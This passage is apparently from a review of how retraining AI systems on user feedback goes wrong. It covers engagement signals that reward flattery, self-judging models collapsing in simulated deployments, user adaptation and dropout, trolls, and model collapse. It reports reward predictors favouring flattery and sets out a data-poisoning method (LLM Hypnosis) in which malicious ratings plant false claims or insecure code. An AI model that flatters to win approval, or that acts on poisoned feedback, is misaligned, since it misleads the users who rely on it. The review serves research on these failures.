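The main reward nevertheless came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The team also trained models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, react with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or send written feedback. The predictions for continuing and for a thumbs-up largely matched the annotators' preferences between versions. But Nie and colleagues decided against training the chat model to maximise them, for four reasons.

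- Feedback arrives late. Users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but do give one to the concrete answer that follows, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups favours long answers over useful questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when replies are full of thanks and good wishes. The predictor therefore favours flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies by type of use, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can do well by recognising the type of use, without assessing the reply.
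- The predictor gives too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns and too little to the quality of the latest reply.

In each case the reaction is genuine, but something other than the reply helped cause it. Nie and colleagues give no figures for these biases, so their relative sizes are unknown.

Annotators also disagree with one another, but random disagreement was less of a problem. Nie and colleagues had three people label each reply pair, then tested reward models on pairs where all three agreed. A model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair picked the better reply 71.0% of the time, about the same as a model trained only on unanimous labels (70.9%). A model without this training scored 66.8%. Errors in different directions partly cancel out over many examples, but when errors consistently favour flattery or long answers, collecting more data only makes the model learn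 them better.

The team kept two of the user signals in a smaller role. When the system generates several replies to a prompt and keeps the best as a training example, the ranking partly depends on predictions of whether the user will continue the conversation and whether they will give a thumbs-up. The team was also cautious because version 12 did well on a reward model but not with users. User behaviour still steers the system because the team measures success by engagement in A/B tests. As a safeguard, the team uses people's actual behaviour to compare finished versions, rather than using predicted behaviour to reward every reply.

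The choice of training prompts also affected the results. Training on prompts from the latest version's traffic increased engagement depth by 10.6% compared with using prompts from older versions. The developers first chose prompts with the lowest predicted scores, a common way to find hard cases. This selected four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because longer conversations score lower regardless of quality. The developers then switched to prompts whose possible replies from the model varied widely in score.

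### 127 simulated deployments

A one-week A/B test cannot show what happens when small errors of judgement accumulate over months of retraining. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this with simulated users. A small language model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, works as an assistant in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day it attempts 30 requests, and a simulated shopper reacts to each result. A judge decides which attempts were good, and the model trains on those attempts, which Kongsilp calls lessons, overnight. The model is regularly scored from 0 to 100 on the same 50 test tasks, which it never trains on. The experiments covered 127 simulated deployments, lasting from two weeks to a year.

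The first experiment compared four judges, with a model that never trained as a baseline.

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The shopper's clear praise, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and what it bought | 27.0 |
| The model itself, hearing the shopper | The same, plus the shopper's words | 23.1 |
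| No training | – | 14.2 |

The models that judged their own work learned quickly at first. By day 7 they averaged 55 without the shopper's words and 45 with them, compared with 62 for models that learned from the true outcome. By day 14 every one scored lower than it had on day 7. To see whether they would recover, Kongsilp ran the version given the shopper's words for a year. Its average peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to the starting level of 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A model that learned from the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 for the rest of the year. Changing how the model stored what it had learned, to protect earlier learning, did not stop the decline.

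The models learned little in WebShop beyond finishing a purchase. They bought something in 19% of the test tasks at first and in 99% after two weeks of learning from the true outcome, but the products matched the requests no better than before. A collapse in WebShop therefore means that the model has stopped buying, and the results may not carry over to subtler skills.

It is not certain why self-judging fails in the long run. Failed attempts made up between 17% and 47% of the lessons in those deployments, but that share only weakly predicted which deployments would end badly. The comparison also changed more than the judge. When attempts were judged by their true outcome, a bad one got no second try, while the other judges allowed one.

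### Thanks for a failed attempt

Kongsilp's alternative to self-judging is a separate small model that interprets the user's reaction. The model sees the request, the user's next action and the user's words, but never the assistant's work. It stays unchanged throughout, so the assistant cannot influence how its work is judged. An early version led to slow but lasting gains over two weeks with a blunt shopper, who said "perfect" only after a fully correct purchase. Four of five deployments scored between 34 and 59 on day 14, after at most seven lessons each.

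Kongsilp then made the shopper behave more like a person, who might be vague, move on without a word or give up politely. In one case the shopper wanted men's loafers for under $60, and when the assistant bought nothing, the shopper replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" A newer version of the reader gave this reply the top score, so the system learned from the failed attempt. Three of the five deployments each learned from one to three such reactions on the first night, fell to scores of 0 to 3 the next day and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

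A single lesson can do this much damage because the first night has so few lessons. Of the 20 WebShop deployments that used some version of the reader, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, 12 ended at 28 or above, and the one that ended lower never learned anything.

This first-night comparison is better evidence than the study's main correlation, because all the models were still about equally good at that point. Across 97 two-week deployments, those with a higher share of failed attempts among the lessons tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). That correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from.

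The next version of the reader works in two steps. It first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, which excludes thanks for the effort, sarcasm, silence and grudging acceptance. If it is, the reader then rates how good the result was. Kongsilp ran both versions on the same 2,622 recorded reactions. The share of give-ups and polite complaints misread as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%, but the share of plain acceptances recognised also fell, from 70% to 59%.

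This test was not fully independent, because Kongsilp built the two-question reader after seeing the failure, and the guide for labelling its training data included an example almost identical to the loafers reply. A larger reader might not fix the problem. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the training data misclassified about half of the sarcastic and politely unhappy messages as approval, even though it had generated them to be sarcastic or unhappy.

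With the two-question reader, four of five deployments scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 of models that learned from the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from one user who politely gave up on the first night. The other four slowly declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, about the level of self-judging. Only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures, but they had about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for models that learned from the true outcome. This shortage may explain the decline, although models with even fewer lessons held their gains for two weeks in the earlier experiment. Kongsilp has not yet tested a model that learns from the true outcome but is limited to two lessons a day, which would help to settle the question.

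### When the user cannot see the result

The simulated shopper always knew whether the purchase was right, but customers often don't. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where an agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer cannot see. The model in this experiment had either 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. In one case, a customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights, and thanked it warmly even though it had failed to do so. The two-question reader correctly classified the customer as satisfied, but the customer was mistaken about the result, so the failure became a lesson. Failed attempts made up 80% of the lessons in this experiment.

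The size of the problem depends on precision, the share of accepted attempts that truly succeeded. On airline tasks before any retraining, users approved of 6% of successes and 30% of failures, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded at 25% of tasks. At these rates, 100 attempts would include 25 successes, of which users would approve 1.5 on average, and 75 failures, of which they would approve 22.5. The system would then train on 24 attempts, about 94% of them failures. Users may have approved of so few successes because some airline tasks require the agent to refuse what the customer wants.

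In general, if s is the share of attempts that succeed, a the approval rate for successes and b the approval rate for failures, then

precision = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

Precision therefore depends on how often the system succeeds, as well as on how well users judge it. Users judged retail tasks much better, approving 50% of successes and 6% of failures. At those rates, about 65% of the lessons are correct if the system succeeds 18% of the time, but only about 30% are correct if it succeeds 5% of the time. When a system starts to do worse during retraining, its lessons also get worse, which can speed up the decline.

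After 30 days of learning from customers' reactions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% on all test tasks and from 25% to 2% on airline tasks. Learning from the true outcome also lowered its overall success rate, from 23% to 13%, even though every lesson was correct. About three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded most often. With this training, its success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which it never practised. With three deployments per condition, the overall difference between 4% and 13% is not statistically significant, though the difference on airline tasks (2% versus 35%) is large.

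Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do as well as what they say. A return or a cancelled booking can reveal a failure that the user could not see at first, and unlike some praise, it isn't motivated by politeness. But such evidence arrives late, and behaviour has its own biases. All the users in the study were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shopper. The models were also very small, so the study doesn't show whether a larger model would judge its own work better, but the arithmetic of precision applies to a model of any size.

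### A signal that stayed reliable with real users

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul et al., 2024) shows that a model can learn from people's ordinary replies over several rounds. In the study's game, a person and a model see the same ten abstract shapes. The person describes three to five target shapes, usually over several messages, and the model selects or deselects shapes in response. The players were paid crowdworkers, and nobody asked them for feedback. After each round, the original model (Idefics2, with eight billion parameters) read the players' messages and classified each of the current version's moves by the reaction that followed. The researchers then retrained the current version on all the records collected so far.

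Over six rounds, the share of games that ended with exactly the right shapes selected rose from 31% to 82%. When the researchers brought back the first model in the final round, it succeeded in 33% of games, so almost none of the gain came from players improving with practice. Pairs of human players always succeeded.

Several features of the game made the reactions trustworthy. Players knew the targets and saw every selection at once, so they could tell whether a move was right. They had little reason to be polite about a mistake, since they could not win until the model corrected it. Each reaction followed a single small move, so it was fairly clear what the player was reacting to.

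In the most successful version, the instructions for classifying messages were also cautious, telling the model to lean towards "negative" when a message sounded neutral. People checked a sample of the classifications and found that more than 90% of the moves labelled positive had drawn a positive or neutral reaction, and this held as the model changed from round to round. The customers in Kongsilp's airline tasks, however, approved of failures more often than successes, so even perfect classification of their messages could not have corrected for that.

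Chen and colleagues got their best results by training only on positive examples. Adding negative ones did not help and seemed to confuse the model, because a rejected selection does not show which of the many other selections was right. In Kojima and colleagues' card game, negative examples helped slightly and also slowed the loss of vocabulary. Chen and colleagues could not have observed this second benefit, because their model produced only commands such as "Deselect E select F" and had no descriptive language to lose.

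## How users adapt, leave or feed in false signals

A public service has less control over who supplies its feedback than Chen and colleagues had in their shape game, where the players wanted the model to succeed and every round used the same kind of paid worker. Users of a public service learn how to phrase requests for the current version, those it serves badly leave, and a few rate its answers dishonestly. All three behaviors change the data for the next round, even if the developer collects it in the same way. Most of the evidence comes from simulations or studies of a fixed model, so the effects over many rounds are largely inferred.

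### Users learn to write for the system

Midjourney generates images from written descriptions, or prompts. In *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) examined 169,620 English prompts from 30,394 people in one of its public beginners' channels. Midjourney answered each prompt with four images, and a user who liked one could ask for a larger version. Users did so for 25% of the prompts, and the researchers took these requests as a sign of satisfaction. They also grouped the prompts into 107,051 threads, each containing one user's attempts at a single picture.

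Successful prompts averaged 16.67 words and the others 14.78. The successful ones also contained a larger share of what the researchers call magic words (10.9% against 9.6%), terms such as "8K" and "highly detailed" that add little to the description but that many users believe improve the picture. Successful prompts also had lower perplexity, meaning that the language model GPT-2 could predict their wording better. In the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, users' prompts became longer and more predictable over the course of the thread, with more magic words.

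This is partly because users were describing the scene better. Someone who asks for a boy and gets a toddler will add an age. But extra magic words and repeated words convey little about the scene, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues think users were also adapting to the wording Midjourney handled best. They could not measure how much each explanation contributed, and the differences are small. A classifier given only the prompt correctly predicted whether the user had enlarged an image 58.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

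A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence that people adapt to a particular model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture in ten attempts. Some used the image generator DALL-E 2 and others its successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. The DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and their images were closer to the target. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced only about half of this improvement, so the other half came from changes in people's prompts. The prompts written for DALL-E 3 gave no significant benefit when run on DALL-E 2.

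A rise in satisfaction after an update may therefore be partly due to users learning to handle the new version. Kojima and colleagues checked for user adaptation in their card game by bringing back the original model, and found no effect. That check would miss learning that only helps with the new version. Jahani and colleagues found this kind of learning by running the same prompts through both the old and new models.

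### Suggestions that change what people write

A system that suggests words can influence users without their having to learn anything. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people type captions for 12 photographs on a phone keyboard. Each person wrote four captions with three suggested words always visible, four with suggestions only when the system was confident, and four with none. The researchers counted a word as predictable if the system would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter, and they applied this test to every caption, including those written without suggestions.

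| Suggestions shown | Words per caption | Unpredictable words per caption |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.6 | 6.7 |
| Always | 13.9 | 5.6 |
| Only when confident | 13.4 | 5.8 |

Captions thus had about one fewer unpredictable word each when written with suggestions. Arnold and colleagues propose two ways this could happen. A writer may accept "man" when they would otherwise have typed "hitter". Or someone about to type "green tennis court" may see "tennis", tap it and leave out "green". In an exploratory analysis planned only after seeing the data, the researchers found fewer adjectives, particularly colour words, in captions written with suggestions always visible.

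When asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, the writers chose the one with constant suggestions 206 times and the one without suggestions 20 times. Their ratings would therefore have favoured the keyboard that removed detail.

Suppose that 40 out of 100 people would call the court green if left alone, but the keyboard's suggestions lead 10 of them to skip the word. If the developer retrains the keyboard on what people type with it, the model learns that 30% of people use "green". It then suggests the word less often, and more people may skip it in the next round. The developer sees declining interest in the colour of tennis courts, although the keyboard caused the decline. Accepted suggestions are ambiguous in the same way. Cursor gives the same reward for an accepted edit whether or not the programmer had been about to write something else.

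Don-Yehiya and colleagues similarly warn that training Midjourney on successful prompts could push the model further towards the wording that users had adopted to suit it. Neither they nor Arnold and colleagues tested this effect by retraining a system on the altered text.

Caption length would be a poor way to detect the problem. In *Machine-in-the-Loop Rewriting for Creative Image Captioning* (2021), people who wrote with a rewriting model produced longer captions, with a wider variety of word sequences, than people who wrote alone. Yet their captions were more predictable, as measured by a language model, and the predictability scores varied less from one caption to another. Text also became more predictable with the keyboard, which shortened it, and on Midjourney, where users lengthened their prompts.

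Logs from a public service can show whether users' language or ideas narrow over time. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) searches 837,989 WildChat conversations for a loss of diversity in users' concepts as OpenAI replaced one GPT version with another. Such a loss would be hard to attribute to training on users' conversations, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides any such training.

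### Dissatisfied users disappear from the data

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 members use the museum's app. Of these, 800 are fluent in English and 200 are still learning it. In each round, the directions satisfy 90% of the fluent readers and 60% of the learners, and the rest stop using the app. Another 80 fluent readers and 20 learners join each round.

| Round | Fluent readers | Learners | Learners' share | Overall satisfaction |
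|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 20.0% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 800 | 140 | 14.9% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 800 | 104 | 11.5% | 86.5% |
| Long run | 800 | 50 | 5.9% | 88.2% |

Overall satisfaction rises by four points although the app serves neither group any better. Retraining could make the app worse for the learners. As they supply less of the data, retraining does less to discourage idioms that confuse them, and their satisfaction rate may fall below 60%.

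Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the process with the equation

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here λₖ(t) is the expected number of users from group k in round t, Rₖ is the group's average error, and bₖ is the number of new users who join. The function ν gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the error rises. In the museum example, ν is 0.9 for fluent readers and 0.6 for learners.

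Even groups that start out nearly equal can diverge. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations, two groups of the same size received almost equally accurate predictions at first. By chance, one group ended up with slightly fewer examples. Training then favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds hardly anyone from the smaller one remained.

They also tested the idea on autocomplete, using tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand crowdworkers retyped tweets from one of the two sets using an autocomplete system, then reported whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate later rounds, since a live experiment would have cost too much. With ordinary training, about 70% of users in the African-American English group stayed. An alternative method ignores examples the model already handles well and gives extra weight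 to those with the largest errors. It raised retention in that group to 85% and lowered it slightly in the other.

The crowdworkers copied tweets assigned to them, so they did not necessarily speak the dialect. The models predicted each word only from the word before it. The experiment shows that people's willingness to stay depends on whose language the system learned from. The prediction that a group would then shrink from round to round comes only from the simulation.

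The loss is not inevitable, either. *Stay or Stray* (2026) proves that in a simplified recommender system with two groups of users, both groups stay if the system can keep telling them apart clearly enough. By analogy, the museum's app might keep both groups of members if it could recognise which members were learning English and write plainer directions for them.

Users can also keep using a system without rating it. Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022, and Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that only 31% of its users ever gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The explicit feedback therefore comes from a minority who may not resemble the other users.

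### Trolls and careless raters

Meta intended from the start to retrain the chatbot on large batches of its conversations. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the technical report released at launch, states that this would require learning methods that could withstand hostile users. Chatbots were much weaker then, but the project remains unusual because Meta published findings on how the public treated the system and how useful their feedback was.

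Xu and colleagues used an automatic classifier to estimate that about 30% of users had adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages. These users did not necessarily rate replies dishonestly. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers judged 80.9% of the replies that users had liked to be good, compared with 76.6% of unrated replies. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. A like therefore still helped identify good replies in adversarial conversations, though less than in ordinary ones.

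In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) used simulated users to test how much damage dishonest users could do. They trained a classifier on the simulated users' labels to separate safe messages from unsafe ones. Its error rate was 4% with honest users, but 31% when half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

The filters train a model on part of the data and compare its predictions with the labels in the rest. Removing each label that disagreed with the prediction lowered the error rate to 19%. The best filter lowered it to 12% by first removing users whose labels disagreed too often and then removing the remaining suspicious labels. Removing exactly the false labels would have lowered it to 8%. Judging users by their whole record worked better because trolls tend to give false labels repeatedly.

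However, no filter helped against trolls who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. The error rate was 21% without a filter and 28% with the filter that had worked best in other cases. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because there were no correctly labelled messages of this kind for comparison. The training sets also contained only about 200 messages each, so false labels had an unusually large effect.

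The gain on real feedback was much smaller. When Xu and colleagues applied a user-level filter to BlenderBot 3's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the accuracy of a reward model trained on them rose from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on about a quarter as many ratings from paid crowdworkers gave 88.8%. Most of the gap between public and paid ratings remained after filtering, probably because much of it came from carelessness and differences of opinion.

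The researchers then retrained the chatbot, using a reward model that combined both kinds of rating with safety data. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the new version's responses to be good, up from 85.3%. This is direct evidence that a developer can improve a system with feedback from a partly hostile public. But the study covers only one update, and Ju and colleagues say they did not study whether errors would accumulate over repeated rounds.

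### Feedback that plants a false claim

Trolls of this kind make a system worse in general, but someone with a specific aim might use ratings to teach it a particular falsehood. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could do this through prompts and ratings alone. The researchers trained models with about seven billion parameters on a simulated feedback log.

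In one experiment, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were malicious and supported a false claim about an invented animal. Before training, the model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. Each question had two answers, so random guessing would give 50%. The weaker version therefore left the model with almost no preference between the true and false answers. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the problem.

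Honest feedback did not cancel out the malicious examples, even when it far outnumbered them. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time before training and 73% of the time after training on 100 malicious examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data. If that holds at larger scales, a service with many users cannot rely on the honest majority to outweigh a few attackers. The experiment does not show whether it holds for commercial logs, which are far larger than 10,000 examples.

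The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 2,000 malicious examples in a set of 5,000, it still gave its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. With 5,000 in a set of 10,000, false content appeared in 16% of answers. Programming was an exception, as training with 200 malicious examples led the model to write a particular kind of insecure code in 60% of its solutions. The researchers suggest that feedback can more easily shift a model between abilities it already has than overturn its existing knowledge. With a second training method, they report an effect of only 11% on multiple-choice questions, though they call the results comparable.

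Experiments on small models may not overestimate the danger. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites work in which larger models were no more resistant to false preference data and often generalised more strongly from it. But Hillel and colleagues could not test the private safeguards of commercial services, and they did not deploy the altered models to see whether later feedback from honest users would correct them.

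If the harm depends on the number of malicious examples, limiting how many each user can contribute should help more than collecting more honest feedback. Developers can also have paid annotators check a sample of the ratings, and can review each user's whole record, as Ju and colleagues did.

Filtering out users who disagree with the model can also remove honest users from groups that the system serves badly. When every simulated user in Ju and colleagues' test was honest, removing the users who disagreed most raised the error rate from 4% to 6%. The training method that helped the African-American English group can instead amplify false labels, because they are often among the examples the model gets most wrong, and the method gives those examples extra weight. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that attackers can easily resemble a minority group, and they leave open whether any method can protect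 against attackers while still serving the minority group.

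## How the system's own words take over the training data

A retraining loop can narrow a system's vocabulary even if every user is honest, keeps using the system and likes all its words equally. The system only has to favour some words slightly when it writes, and then learn from what it wrote. Kojima and colleagues proposed this as one cause of the vocabulary decline over the fourteen rounds of their card game.

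### Two words for the same room

Suppose the museum's visitors don't care whether the app says "gallery" or "hall". The people who wrote its first training sentences chose "gallery" 60% of the time, and the model has learned exactly that 60% probability. The engineers sample from the model at a temperature of 0.5.

A temperature of T raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The formula in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) divides the model's raw scores by T, which is equivalent. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16 before rescaling. Since 0.36 is 69% of their total, visitors see "gallery" 69% of the time.

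If the engineers train the next model on this output alone, it learns to use "gallery" 69% of the time. The temperature raises that to 84%, and the next two rounds raise it to 96% and 99.8%. Each round squares the odds of "gallery" over "hall", which start at 1.5 to 1 and rise to 2.25, 5.1, 25.6 and 657. After four rounds "hall" has almost vanished, although it was never wrong and nobody objected to it.

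Now suppose that people write half of the training text in every round, and still choose "gallery" 60% of the time.

| Round | "Gallery" in the output, no human-written text | "Gallery" in the output, half human-written text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 84% | 77% |
| 3 | 96% | 82% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 86% |
| Long run | 100% | 90% |

The human sentences pull the share of "gallery" in the training text back towards 60%, while the temperature raises its share in the output. The two effects balance when "gallery" makes up 75% of the training text. A model trained on that text produces "gallery" 90% of the time, and mixing its output equally with the human sentences gives 75% again. The human-written half therefore stops the shift, but only after the minority word has fallen from 40% of the output to 10%.

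A milder temperature delays the takeover without preventing it. At 0.9, with no human-written text, "gallery" needs 20 rounds to reach 97%.

Real systems should narrow more slowly than this. Most words are interchangeable only in some sentences, and where context determines the word, temperature has little effect. Negative examples also penalise some uses of the favoured word. Kojima and colleagues ran their system at a temperature of 0.5, and it still used more than 100 different words after fourteen rounds.

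### Losing rare words by chance

At a temperature of 1, the output follows the learned probabilities, so sampling does not systematically make "gallery" more common. Words can still disappear by chance. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of rolling a fair die ten times without getting a 2, which happens about 16% of the time. A die reweighted to match those ten rolls would never show a 2.

In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) works out the same process for words. If a word has frequency p and the model writes M words of new training text, the chance that the word never appears in it is (1 − p)^M. For a word that appeared once in a text of that length, this is about 37%. A simple model that gives unseen words zero probability can never produce the missing word again.

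Biologists call this process Wright–Fisher drift when it happens to gene variants in a small population. A word's frequency stays the same on average from one round to the next, but random changes accumulate. If the museum's app uses "gallery" or "hall" 1,000 times a round at a temperature of 1, the share of "gallery" typically moves by about 1.5 percentage points a round, in either direction. A temperature of 0.5 raises that share by nine points in the first round. If drift continues until only one word remains, "hall", the less common word, has a 40% chance of being that word.

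Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long a word is likely to last. If it appears c times in the original data, the chance that it has disappeared after k rounds is at most about e^(−c/k). For a word that appears once, this limit is again 37% after one round. Common words are likely to last much longer. A word that appears 100 times has less than a 0.01% chance of disappearing within ten rounds, and the limit reaches 37% only after 100 rounds.

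Many of the words in any vocabulary are rare. Riis fitted a simple model, which chooses each word based on the previous two, to the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. The model then generated a replacement text, and Riis repeated the process for 12 rounds.

| Share of each text replaced per round | Words surviving | Three-word sequences surviving |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 83–86% | 66–72% |
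| Half | 81–84% | 62–68% |
| All | 41–47% | 17–21% |

Phrases disappear faster than words because all their parts have to survive in the right order. Once a phrase is gone, Riis's model falls back on whatever usually follows the last word alone, so its prose becomes more generic before its vocabulary shrinks much. The loss is sometimes welcome. When Riis planted rare spelling variants in Austen's text, they declined along with good rare words.

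Unlike these simple models, current language models give some probability to words missing from the latest training data. Kojima and colleagues also restarted each round from GPT-2, which had learned a far larger vocabulary elsewhere. A word that drops out of the training data can therefore, in principle, return.

### How far a preference can grow

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) derives a limit on how far a measurable property of the output, such as how often it contains "gallery", can move from its level in human text as the training data grows. The developer starts with a set of human-written examples. Each round adds m new human-written examples and k examples written by the current model, and the developer retrains on everything collected so far.

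The answer depends on whether the training method is consistently calibrated. A method is consistently calibrated with error δ if the average value of the chosen property in the trained model's outputs is within δ of its average in the training data. This has to hold for any mix of outputs in the training data, because the mix changes from round to round.

The paper illustrates the condition with photographs of healthcare workers. Two thirds show nurses and one third show doctors, but nobody could tell which from the picture. A model that always picks the likelier label calls everyone a nurse, and its labels then enter the next training set and make nurses even more common there. A model that picks labels at random in the right proportions gets many photographs wrong but keeps the share of nurses at two thirds.

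If the condition holds and δ does not grow with the dataset, the shift never exceeds

((m + k) / m) · δ

however many rounds the loop runs. With equal amounts of new human-written and model-written text the limit is 2δ, and with one human-written example in five it is 5δ.

The formula comes from finding where the training data stops moving. If the data has moved a distance b away from human text, the model's output can be off by b + δ. A batch of k such outputs and m human-written examples is then off by k(b + δ)/(m + k). The training data stops moving when this equals b, which happens when b = kδ/m. At that point the output is off by b + δ, which equals δ(m + k)/m.

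The two-word example almost exactly reaches this limit. A temperature of 0.5 can move a word's share by at most 15 percentage points, when the share is close to 75%. With half the new text human-written, the formula's limit is 30 points, and "gallery" did rise by 30, from 60% to 90%. Keeping the old text slows the rise but doesn't change where it ends. However, a developer who measured only the first model would have found a shift of nine points, doubled it and expected "gallery" to stop at 78%. Taori and Hashimoto estimated δ from the first model in their experiments, and they acknowledge that this estimate can be too low.

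### When nobody adds human-written text

If m is zero, the formula divides by zero and the limit is infinite. This doesn't mean that the output changes without restraint, because the formula is a simplified version of a tighter limit:

(1 + Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ (k/nᵢ) · Πⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁ᵗ (nⱼ − m)/nⱼ) · δ

Here t is the number of rounds and nᵢ is the size of the dataset in round i. When m is zero, every factor in the product equals 1, and the expression becomes

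(1 + k/n₁ + k/n₂ + … + k/nₜ) · δ

Because the dataset grows by k each round, the fractions shrink, and their sum is roughly the natural logarithm of nₜ/n₀, where n₀ is the starting size. The limit still grows indefinitely, but slowly. The dataset would have to grow about 55-fold for the limit to reach 5δ.

The original human-written text slows the shift because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the growing dataset. If the developer threw away the old data after every round, the errors could add up by as much as δ per round.

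### Quotation marks after thirteen rounds

Taori and Hashimoto tested their predictions on text by having GPT-2 finish sentences from a collection of web text. They began with 20,000 human-written examples and added 5,000 each round, 4,000 of them written by the model. Because repetitive outputs often contained strings of quotation marks, they used the average number of quotation marks per output as a rough measure of repetition.

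One study compared two ways of generating text. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the most likely candidates, here those whose probabilities add up to 90%. Beam search tracks several partial sentences at once to look for the most probable complete one. After 13 rounds, the number of quotation marks had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

The rise with beam search was larger than the limit they had calculated. They point out that a system that searches for the most likely sentence isn't guaranteed to be consistently calibrated. Underestimating δ, as in the two-word example, would have the same effect.

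The preferred direction can also be towards less of something undesirable. The share of toxic outputs stayed at 14.5% with sampling but fell from 14.5% to 11.5% with beam search, even though 23% of the human-written text was toxic. This fall would look like a safety improvement to an operator, but it came partly from the same process that multiplied the quotation marks.

A model's accuracy can rise while its bias grows, as an experiment with images showed. A classifier learned from a dataset in which half the pictures showed dogs, then labelled 80% of each new batch itself. Over 90 rounds, its accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, while its tendency to answer "dog" rose by only 0.8 points. Bias grew much more on a task where the first model's labels already differed widely from people's. People had labelled 70% of the figures in certain activities as female. The first model labelled 90%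 as female, and after 16 rounds the share was 97%.

Taori and Hashimoto then tried to stabilise beam search by overfitting the model, training it until it had nearly memorised its examples. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that such models reproduce the proportions in their training data even when they always give their top answer. With overfitting, the final model produced only 0.8 quotation marks per output instead of 5.7. But it became far worse at predicting new text, and its perplexity rose from 32 to 599. A quarter of the five-word sequences it wrote also came straight from the training data, compared with 11% for ordinary beam search and 2% for sampling. The experiment is a useful test of the theory, but few developers would want to deploy the resulting model.

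### Replacing old data or keeping it

The best-known research on this problem is about models that learn from text other models have put on the internet. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that training language models on their own output can lead to model collapse. *RAG Collapse* summarises this as the probabilities concentrating on fewer and fewer words until the text no longer resembles the original.

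In the basic version of that experiment, each model learns only from the output of the one before. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) shows, for simple linear models, that the outcome depends on whether the older data is kept.

| Training data in each round | Human-written share | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| A new batch of model output, always the same size | Zero after the first round | Grows without limit |
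| A new and larger batch of model output each time | Zero after the first round | Grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds |
| All data so far, including the original | Falls gradually towards zero | Stays below a fixed limit |

The last row looks more reassuring than Taori and Hashimoto's result, in which the limit keeps rising if nobody adds human-written text. The two results involve different kinds of error. In the linear models, each round adds random estimation errors, which shrink as the dataset grows. The bias from a low sampling temperature does not shrink with more data. In the two-word example, if a developer keeps all the old text but adds only the app's output, "gallery" makes up about 90% of the collection once it has grown elevenfold. Keeping old data therefore protects well against losing words by chance, but less well against a system that consistently favours some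 words.

Researchers still disagree about how dangerous collapse is. *Position* (2025), a paper on what the term means, argues that a constant share of human text is enough to prevent collapse but isn't necessary, since the error can stay limited even as that share falls towards zero. It disputes the view that model-written text generally harms later models unless its share of the data shrinks to almost nothing. Part of the disagreement is over the definition. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* defines collapse as error that grows without limit, and by that standard the museum app with half human-written text is stable, even though it has nearly stopped using the word "hall".

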